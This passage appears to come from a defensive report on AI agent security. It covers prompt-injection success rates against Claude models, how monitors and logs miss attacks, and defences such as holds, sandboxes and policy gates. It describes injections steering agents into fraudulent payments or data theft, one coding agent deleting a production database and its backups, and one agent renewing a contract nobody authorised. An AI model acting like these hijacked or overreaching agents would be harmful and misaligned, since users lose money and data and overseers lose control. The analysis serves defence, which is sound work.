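Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, show this clustering because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In the July tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%. If those successes had been spread independently across the scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. Instead,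 all 15 were in a single scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and the rate in the other 13 was zero.

The older Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern on coding tasks. Shade succeeded in 7% of its attempts. At that rate, 200 independent attempts on each scenario would almost certainly break all 40, but 17 were never broken.

This kind of variation always makes the formula overestimate the chance of at least one success. If each scenario has its own fixed success rate *p*, the correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ across scenarios. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives a figure at least as high, because in scenarios where attacks usually succeed, most later attempts only repeat an earlier success. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate stays at 5% however many attempts are made.

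The attacks also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. The larger collection gave the weaker defence. Unfamiliar attacks hijacked the version trained on 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording, so thousands of successes may represent only a few distinct attacks. With only 40 tasks, the gap could partly be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three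 of the four set-ups they tried.

Correlation between attempts also weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. Anthropic ran ten attacks in each of 110 browser scenarios against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 110 independent results, and the limit would be 2.7%.

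### How an adaptive attacker beats the average

Clustering is reassuring only while the attacks stay fixed. An attacker who learns from failures can raise the success rate from one attempt to the next, and one who finds a weak spot can return to it, so the formula can underestimate the risk.

Gray Swan trained a newer version of its Shade attacker for longer than the old one and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios, while the new one succeeded in 90.93% and broke all 40. The model and the number of attempts were the same in both tests, so no formula could have predicted the new version's success rate from the old one's.

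Detection helped much less against repeated attempts than against single ones. When Anthropic added its classifiers for tool outputs, the new attacker's success rate per attempt fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 did better with the classifiers on, with attacks succeeding in 12.80% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios. However, its results depend heavily on which model answered. Without the classifiers, every successful attack came from requests that a separate filter had passed to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

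Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with each attempt. But an attacker can practise elsewhere. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of successful attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. An attacker could also fail hundreds of times on a private copy of an agent and send only the finished attack to real users, whose logs would then contain a single attempt.

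Public competitions show that even when few attacks succeed, every system can fail given enough attempts. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on AI agents, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, as The Decoder reported. Every system failed at least once. In a later competition, described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and none of the models resisted them all.

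Adapting an attack doesn't always work so well. Help Net Security's report also covers PIPETTE, a training method built by the same researchers. It rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques, then teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. That raises the risk for anyone whose work resembles those tasks, but 250 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would have succeeded on about 71% of them.

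### Mistakes that accumulate without an attacker

An agent's own mistakes also add up. If a task requires *H* correct steps, and the agent gets each one right independently with probability *r*, it completes the task with probability *r* raised to the power *H*. This is the same formula with *r* in place of 1 − *qb*.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured how success declines as steps accumulate, using nine models and 10,664 runs. Three of the four kinds of task gave the model a series of operations, such as updates to account balances. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each point before it could learn the next. Mittal tested whether a steady geometric decay, a sudden threshold or a straight line best described the decline. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

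The hidden-chain task produced the steepest losses. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step ones. These were older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the success rates are out of date. The shape of the decline is more useful, and it departs from the simple formula. DeepSeek-V3 solved all the four-step chains, 67% of the eight-step ones and 27% of the 16-step ones. A constant error rate that gives 67% at eight steps would give 82% at four and 45% at 16, so the model's success rate fell faster than the formula predicts.

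Consistent with that pattern, average accuracy per step in the long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents seldom recovered after an error. An assistant that misreads one balance, for example, will carry the mistake into every later calculation. Short tests can therefore make a long task look safer than it is, even if the tester applies the formula correctly.

Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the model had to process. Shortening the history made success decline faster as steps increased, while giving all the operations in a single turn left the rate of decline about the same. This suggests that long text was not the main cause of the decline, though shortening the history can also remove information the agent needs.

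Mittal's projections for real work are less reliable. Mittal projects a success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks and 24% for hundred-step tasks, supposedly from an average *r* of 0.61. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the hundredth practically zero. Averaging separate curves for stronger and weaker models could give higher figures, but Mittal attributes the projections to the single average.

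### When no single step is harmful

The formulas so far assume that harm happens at a particular step, where a detector either catches or misses it. The supplier list leak had no such step, since each action on its own could have been ordinary bookkeeping.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict such leaks. They describe an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert each combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Access to sensitive data alone is rated mild. Once the agent has also used a network tool in a way that cannot be undone, the run counts as a violation and stays one.

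The researchers then model the run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level, and estimate these chances from recorded runs. An agent at the mild level, for example, had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. If **P** is the table of these chances, raising it to the power *h* gives the chance of a violation within *h* steps. An agent at the mild level has a 46% chance of a violation within five steps.

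The data consist of 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, averaging about eight steps. Results varied so much by task type that the overall average is of little use.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67% |
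| System administration | 90 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% | Under 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that looks up the chance for the current type of task and risk level, and raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold. They compared it with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku as a judge, using 72 runs kept out of the training data.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
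|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge, three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor also gave 3.7 steps of warning on average, but simply flagging every communication and data-handling run from the start would probably have matched its error rates. If the 72 test runs had the same mix of tasks and violations as the full set, as the researchers intended, they included 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them violating. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violating runs (94.7%) and wrongly flag four of the 34 safe ones (11.8%), exactly the monitor's rates. The test therefore gives little evidence that tracking an agent's risk level step by step adds anything to knowing what kind of task it has.

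The labels also favour the monitor, because it tracks risk using the same rules that determine the labels. These rules cover which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, but not what it sent. As Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, the rules could still count a violation if an agent removed every private detail from a summary before emailing it. A judge that correctly considered that email harmless would then be scored as having missed a violation. The 100% rate for communication tasks may partly reflect how often those tasks require both reading sensitive files and sending messages.

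Their claim that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation follows from the model's structure. An agent can reach the violated level from every other level and can never leave it, so the chance of a violation approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the researchers recommend using the chance of a violation within the expected length of a task. Even that figure is approximate, because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Predictions of the next level improved from 75% to 82% when the model also took the previous level into account.

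The study's definition of a leak is still useful because it requires sensitive data, a network tool and an irreversible action in the same run. A defence can therefore prevent a leak by blocking any one of the three, without judging any single step.

### Why a structural limit does not wear away

A payment gate that blocks all payments to unlisted accounts will block them however many times an agent tries. For these payments, *b* is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of steps.

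The gate may have a gap, however, and attempts to exploit it tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the gate contains a mistake an attacker knows how to exploit. Over 100 attacked steps, the chance of at least one fraudulent payment stays at 5%. With a detector that has an independent 1% chance of missing each attack, it passes 5% at the sixth step and reaches 63% by the last. But if the gate has the gap, all 100 fraudulent payments go through, so the expected number is five with the gate and one with the detector.

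Whether the chance of any failure or the total loss matters more depends on the harm. If the agent guards a single password, the first leak does nearly all the damage, so the chance of any failure matters more and a structural gate is far better than a detector. With payments, each failure adds to the loss, and a gap in the gate that stays open could cost more than a detector's scattered misses. A daily spending cap limits the loss in either case. Correcting a faulty rule in the gate closes that route for every later step and every user, while retraining a detector only makes misses less frequent.

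## When an alarm comes too late

In the miss rates so far, an attack counts as caught whenever a detector raises an alarm. But an alarm prevents harm only if someone can still stop or undo the action. Once the invoice assistant's payment to a fraudster has settled, a correct alarm may protect the next payment but does not recover the money.

### Before, during or after the action

A blocking check, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, holds an action until the check is complete. Any alarm comes before the action runs, but every action the check covers has to wait, even the harmless ones. A parallel monitor examines the agent's steps while the agent keeps working, which avoids the wait. But the step that triggers an alarm may already have taken effect, so the monitor mostly prevents later steps. A log review happens after the run, when reviewers have the whole record and plenty of time.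 It suits slow harms, such as a false note in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later.

Whether a late alarm helps depends on three durations. Detection latency is the time between a harmful action and the alarm about it. Response time is how long a person or a program then takes to act, for instance by cutting off the agent and asking the bank to cancel a payment. The reversal window is the time during which it is still possible to stop or undo the side effect. A late alarm can prevent the harm only if:

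detection latency + response time < reversal window

Suppose an attacker gets the invoice assistant to make ten payments a minute, and its monitor takes five minutes to raise an alarm. The assistant has made 50 payments by then, and 150 if the user takes another ten minutes to stop it. If each payment can be cancelled within 30 seconds, the user can recover only the last five, whereas a 20-minute window would let them recover all 150. In general, the number of payments the user can't recover is *r*(*L* + *R* − *W*), or zero if that is negative, where *r* is the number of payments per minute and *L*, *R* and *W* are the monitor's latency, the user's response time and the cancellation window in minutes.

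A five-minute latency is realistic. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an experiment by Jesse Griggs of the security company Red Canary, in which software responded automatically to ransomware in Amazon's cloud storage. Even so, the activity logs took about six minutes to arrive, which is enough time for an agent making ten payments a minute to make 60.

### How long side effects stay reversible

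Reversal windows for everyday side effects range from seconds to months.

| Side effect | Reversal window | Does an alarm after five minutes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail message | 5 to 30 seconds, as the user chooses | No |
| US consumer's credit card purchase | 60 days from the first statement to dispute a billing error | Yes, if the dispute succeeds |
| US consumer's money transfer abroad | Generally 30 minutes, unless the recipient already has the money | Often, if the response is quick |
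| Instant US bank transfer | None after it settles, which takes seconds | No |
| Bitcoin transfer | None once the network has confirmed it | Rarely |
| File deleted from Google Drive | 30 days in the bin | Yes, unless the agent also empties the bin |

Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the four cancellation periods a user can choose, and the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that Undo Send is the only way to recall a message. Even the longest period is a tenth as long as the monitor's latency.

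Almost any monitor could raise an alarm within the 60 days allowed for disputing a card purchase, but opening a dispute in time doesn't guarantee a refund. A user who gave the agent the card may find it hard to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. Recovering an instant transfer or bitcoin payment usually depends on the recipient's cooperation, which a fraudster is unlikely to offer.

A deleted file can be recovered only while a copy survives. *The Write Side of the Agent* (tianpan.co) recounts how a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The company then spent days reconstructing records from its payment processor's emails. If it had kept a backup that the agent's credentials could not access, it could have restored most of the data even if the alarm had come the next morning.

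### How fast detectors work

A blocking check has to be quick because the agent waits for it at every step. The detector in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes an average of 25 milliseconds per call. A small language model converts each step into a list of numbers, which a second network uses to update a summary of the run. The summary has a fixed size, so the detector doesn't have to reprocess a growing history. It uses the summary and the proposed action to predict the state that would follow, and scores the risk of immediate harm from the action and the risk of a gradual build-up of danger. It blocks the action if the immediate risk is high enough and holds it if the combined risk is high enough.

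Detectors that reason in words are much slower. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per call in the same tests. Over a task of 100 actions, DreamGuard would add 2.5 seconds and SafePred 12 to 32 minutes.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long tasks, by an average of 3.6 steps. Lin and colleagues trained and tested it on separate runs from the same collection, SafetyDrift. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe runs, with DreamGuard intervening in time in 26, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 99.9%. In SafetyDrift, the type of task alone predicted most violations, so some early alarms may reflect the user's request more than the agent's actions.

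DreamGuard's share of early interventions fell to 34.8% on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of leaks, credential abuse and injections that was not used in training. That figure excludes cases where DreamGuard stopped the hazardous action itself, which would also have prevented the harm. It intervened at some point in 77.2% of the unsafe runs, so it stopped between 34.8% and 77.2% of them in time. Across all four benchmarks, it wrongly interrupted between 3.7% and 29.4% of safe runs.

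Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard with a live agent based on GPT-5.1, an older model, on 100 cases adapted from ASSE-Security. The agent handled 73% of the unsafe cases safely, compared with 19% without any defence, while its success on harmless cases fell from 94% to 90%. A fast blocking check therefore avoids late alarms, but it still misses some unsafe actions and raises some false alarms.

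A parallel monitor can process each step quickly and still raise its alarm too late. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that processes each step in under a millisecond. It learns what healthy runs look like and adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold, so it often needs several steps of evidence. On AFTraj-2K, another group's collection of agent runs, it caught about half of the failures that had nine or more steps left to run and none of those with three or fewer. Because 61% of the failures had three or fewer steps left, it caught fewer than 5% overall. Faster processing would not have helped, because the runs ended before the monitor had enough evidence.

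### When the log looks normal

A log review can fail however long the reversal window is. Anthropic observes that a successful theft appears in the log as an authorised call. This is because a log entry typically records the account, tool, parameters and result, which can all look normal for a fraudulent payment. The entry omits the invoice text that influenced the call, so the fraud goes undetected unless something else prompts an investigation.

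O'Reilly gives a real example, ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The stolen data went to a web domain that had expired but was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The researchers had re-registered the domain for about five dollars. The traffic looked legitimate to every security control.

For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, despite the added delay. It also claims that no signal remains afterwards, which is true if the log records only actions. An operator who also keeps everything the agent read could later find the hidden instruction in the invoice, or compare the account number with details the supplier had confirmed by other means. That requires storing a lot of sensitive text, and someone still has to examine it before it is too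 late to act.

Structural defences can slow detection. Anthropic runs code for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with limited access to the real one. This isolation also prevents companies' security software from seeing what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

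### Counting minutes of exposure

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports a proposal to track these delays directly, from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Their measure, "attack surface minutes", is how long a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. They want operators to use it to decide when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, or manual responses with automatic ones.

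With a five-minute alarm and a ten-minute response, the invoice assistant would have at least 15 such minutes. The measure leaves out how much an agent can do in that time, which could be one payment or 150, so an operator also needs to know how fast the agent acts. Help Net Security similarly criticises the proposal for counting minutes when agents act in milliseconds.

Rittenhouse and Johnson propose shortening the response time with circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. In the example, suspending the assistant instantly would cut the total from 150 payments to 50, but it would also stop the assistant at every false alarm. AWS's *Agentic security*, which summarises the same proposal, therefore recommends containing some behaviour automatically and leaving the rest to human judgement.

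Operators are supposed to collect at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Those agents run without properly tuned alarms in the meantime. Changing the model may restart the process. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. It worked well after recalibration on the new model. A rule that refuses every tool call lacking explicit permission needs no data on normal behaviour, and Rittenhouse and Johnson consider it the most important control for agents.

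### Undoing, compensating and restoring

Even a response inside the window may not reverse all the harm. Undoing an effect removes it, as when a user restores a file from the bin. Compensating for an effect means taking a new action to offset the damage. A refund can recover the money from a bad payment, but the genuine supplier may still have gone unpaid for a week. No response can make a disclosed secret private again. The operator can replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working, but can't do the same for a leaked medical record.

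*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between reversible and irreversible actions with an agent that books a holiday. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, software can cancel the other reservations, perhaps for a fee, but it cannot recall the email.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two of the research systems that automate this kind of recovery. In SagaLLM, a model writes a compensating action for each step in advance, and the system runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. In STRATUS, an undo agent keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. Both approaches work only for actions that have an inverse.

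Mohammadi and colleagues measured what happens when an alarm comes too late. They set up 500 cases in which a workflow should have withheld a message, for example because another step had failed or the information was out of date.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Holding messages until the workflow is complete | 0 |

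Every method also delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of legitimate cases, so holding messages blocked no legitimate ones. However, the result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the messages so that the software did not hold them, 300 went out.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo a payment or a sent email. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own state, such as its conversation and working files. Restoring it doesn't change the bank's ledger or the recipient's inbox, which are on other people's computers. The restored agent also has no record of having paid, so it may pay again.

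In tests reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number each time, so the simulated bank treated the request as a new payment. The experiment used one model and simulated services, but *ACRFence* also collects reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults from users of 12 agent frameworks. None of the 12 guarantees that a call takes effect exactly once. An outsider who benefits from the duplicate may also have a reason to make the agent crash.

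*Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains why saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. If the software saves after each payment, a crash between the payment and the save leads to a second payment. If it saves before the payment, a crash between the two can leave the bill unpaid but marked as paid in the agent's records. The remedy is a lasting record outside the agent, or a payment service that can recognise repeat requests. In Atomix, the software around each tool supplies the reference number, so a retry can carry the same one. Few researchers have worked on these problems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep information over time.

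Rollback works much better before anything has left the system. Dubey used two checks to find faulty runs. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and the other checked whether the agent had made every necessary call. Software then returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check had failed. This recovered 45% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs broke no correct run. The agents were small models working with mock tools, and the repair came before the answer reached anyone, so there was no payment or message to take back.

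### Lengthening the window

Operators usually can't change how long a bank allows for cancellation, but they can delay sending a payment to the bank. Gmail's undo button works the same way. Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* explains that Gmail waits for the chosen period before sending a message, so the button cancels a message that hasn't left yet. Saving the message as a draft extends the wait until a person sends it.

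Payment software could hold each of the invoice assistant's payments for two hours. An alarm that takes five minutes and a response that takes ten would then come well before the transfer, so the payment could be stopped even if transfers are irrevocable. The hold is a structural defence that makes a slow detector useful. But it doesn't lower the detector's miss rate, so a fraudulent payment that raises no alarm still goes out after two hours.

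*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all of a task's effects until the task ends. The agent edits a temporary copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Software records which earlier results each change or message draws on. At the end, the software checks everything together, then releases or discards it. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the combined record shows that the message derives from a secret.

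Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its developers' tests before any harm took effect. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only afterwards. The developers built the 45 workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Some tasks are hard to stage because the agent needs a real response before it can continue. Atomix lets reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, go ahead immediately so that the agent gets a real confirmation. It holds irreversible actions and tells the agent they are queued. However, it can't release two held actions as a single unit, so if the bank accepts a payment and the mail server then rejects the accompanying notice, the payment still stands.

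The software itself adds little delay. Cordon took a median of about 4 milliseconds to roll back a failed step, and tasks ran about 25% to 28% faster with it. But that comparison excludes time spent waiting for approval, and the test rejected some of the risky actions, which may have cut those tasks short.

The main drawback is the hold. At ten payments a minute, a two-hour hold keeps 1,200 payments pending at any time. The delay hardly matters for bills due next week, but it could do more damage than most attacks if it held up a warning about a service failure. The delays also add up, so an agent that has to send five messages and wait for a reply to each before sending the next would lose ten hours.

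Operators can reduce the delay by holding only the actions that could do serious damage. They can also shorten the hold, as long as it lasts longer than the detection latency plus the response time. If the alarm fires within five minutes and suspension is automatic, a six-minute hold would be enough. If the only person who can respond is asleep, operators have to hold the payments until morning.

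## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A hold on payments gives people time to stop a fraud, but it only helps if something alerts them to the fraud. Other structural limits work without an alert because they remove something the harm depends on, such as a tool, a password or a free choice of payee. The simplest of these is to withhold a capability. An assistant without a payment tool can't pay a fraudster, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so, but it also can't pay legitimate bills such as electricity.

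### Which combinations to avoid

Operators rarely have to withhold every capability, because many attacks need several at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can supply all three, as an email tool does if it can send replies and read an inbox that strangers can write to.

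Willison points out that an agent can leak data through any web request, even one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. Companies usually fix such leaks in their own products by closing the channel. But users who connect tools from different makers can still give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and Willison advises them to avoid that combination entirely. Filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks don't change his advice, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

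The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover every fraudulent payment. An assistant that sees nothing private but can pay any account lacks one of the three capabilities and can still lose the user's money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's idea, covers this case as well. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted data.
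- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

A person or another reliable check has to supervise an agent that needs all three. The invoice assistant has all three, because suppliers' emails are untrusted, the bank account is a sensitive system, and a payment changes something.

| Version of the invoice assistant | Avoids the lethal trifecta? | Satisfies the Rule of Two? |
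|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole inbox and can email anyone | No | Only with supervision |
| Reads invoices in a separate mailbox, sees nothing else private and can pay any account | Yes | Only with supervision |
| Reads the whole inbox but can only draft payments for the user to approve | Yes | Yes |
| Pays bills from records the user typed in and never opens an email | Yes | Yes |
| Reads invoices and enters the totals in a test ledger with no real accounts | Yes | Yes |

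A partial restriction can satisfy the rule. In Meta's example, an email assistant lacks property C if it can send email only to trusted recipients. By the same reasoning, an invoice assistant that can pay only accounts on a confirmed list would satisfy the rule, and its safety would depend on how carefully someone compiled that list.

Meta also lets an agent switch properties partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose all ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session resets the count, but if the assistant loads notes containing the text of an old invoice, the untrusted data comes back with them. The rule does little about an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. For example, an assistant that works only from the user's records could still pay the same bill twice.

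### Switching tools off in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that blocks many of ChatGPT's connections to external systems. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

The setting turns off agent mode, file downloads and deep research, a feature that runs long web searches. ChatGPT can still browse saved copies of web pages, but it makes no live requests that an attacker's website could receive. It also stops retrieving images from the web, which closes one of the channels Willison describes. The restrictions are deterministic, so an injection that leads the model to try a disabled tool has no effect.

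In Lockdown Mode, a prompt injection can still affect what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* (December 2026) warns that hidden instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file could make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't change the memory feature or restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, because it may still get out through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

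In company accounts, administrators choose which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app change or send something only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result. A payment does not meet this condition if the payee might be an attacker, because the payee sees the money arrive.

Lockdown Mode would stop the invoice assistant from doing its job. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

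### How a sandbox works

A coding agent is of little use if it can't run commands. A sandbox lets it run them but restricts which files and servers they can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code.

When the agent generates a command that runs a script, the sandbox software starts the script inside limits that the operating system enforces. The script can read and change files in the current project folder, but it can't change files elsewhere. The same limits apply to every program that the script starts, so the agent can't get around them by putting a forbidden step in a second script. Users can also allow or block access to particular files and folders.

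The script has no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to approved domains. If the script requests a new domain, the proxy prompts the user for approval.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox's network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out sensitive files, such as the keys a programmer uses to log in to other computers. Without the file limit, the agent could escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

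Claude Code's web version runs in a cloud sandbox and also keeps credentials outside it, so an attacker who takes over everything inside the sandbox cannot steal the user's GitHub access token. To upload changes to GitHub, the agent sends them to a proxy using a weaker credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the upload goes to the branch set for the task. It then attaches the user's token and forwards the request to GitHub.

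OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, likewise recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context, and also recommends making them short-lived and specific to a task. Expiry matters because stopping an agent may not cancel a token it has already passed to another service.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before running commands inside the limits. Anthropic's claim that sandboxing fully isolates a successful injection is overstated, because an injected agent could still ruin the files in the project folder or send data to an approved domain. If the bank's domain is approved, the network limit lets through fraudulent payments as well as honest ones.

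### Rules for each tool call

A policy gate can allow one payment and block another, because a payment call has named fields that software can check against a rule. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the values in the call, and a fallback for blocked calls. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do or return an error message to the agent.

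In Progent's notation, a forbid rule and an allow rule for the invoice assistant might look like this:

```
forbid pay when { not (account in ["PAPER-1182", "CLEAN-4471"]) },
    fallback return "This account is not on the confirmed list."

allow pay when { amount <= 2000 },
    fallback return "This payment is over the limit."
```

When the assistant calls the payment tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and blocks the call if none do.

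| Proposed payment | Forbid rule applies? | Allow rule applies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $640 to PAPER-1182 | No | Yes | The payment goes ahead |
| $640 to an unlisted account | Yes | Not reached | Progent blocks it |
| $3,000 to PAPER-1182 | No | No | Progent blocks it by default |

After a block, the agent receives an error message and can carry on with the other bills.

Rules of this kind check only the values in the current call, so ten payments of $1,900 to PAPER-1182 would all go through. A daily cap needs software that keeps a running total, such as the payment service. This fits OpenAI's guide, which advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls.

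Fixed rules can also allow actions that fall outside the agent's task. In the guide's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

### Who writes the rules

Progent has a language model write new rules for each task. The model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any untrusted data. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if it decides that they might.

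Ordinary software then checks the proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *P*′ is the proposed set of rules, the software tests whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this condition for all possible values. If it holds, Progent applies the new rules automatically. If it doesn't, the change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator chose in advance. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

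The solver can establish that a change would expand the agent's permissions, but not whether the user would want that. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this week's bills without naming the suppliers. The first set of rules can't include the suppliers' accounts because the assistant hasn't opened the invoices yet. Once it does, adding any payee expands its permissions, and whoever approves the change has to tell the real suppliers from the fraudster.

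Operators can decide this beforehand with fixed rules, which take priority over the rules the model writes. These fixed rules have to explicitly forbid payments to all accounts except the confirmed ones, as in the example above. If they only allowed payments to the confirmed accounts, the model's rules would apply to any other payment and might allow it.

### Progent's results in its developers' tests

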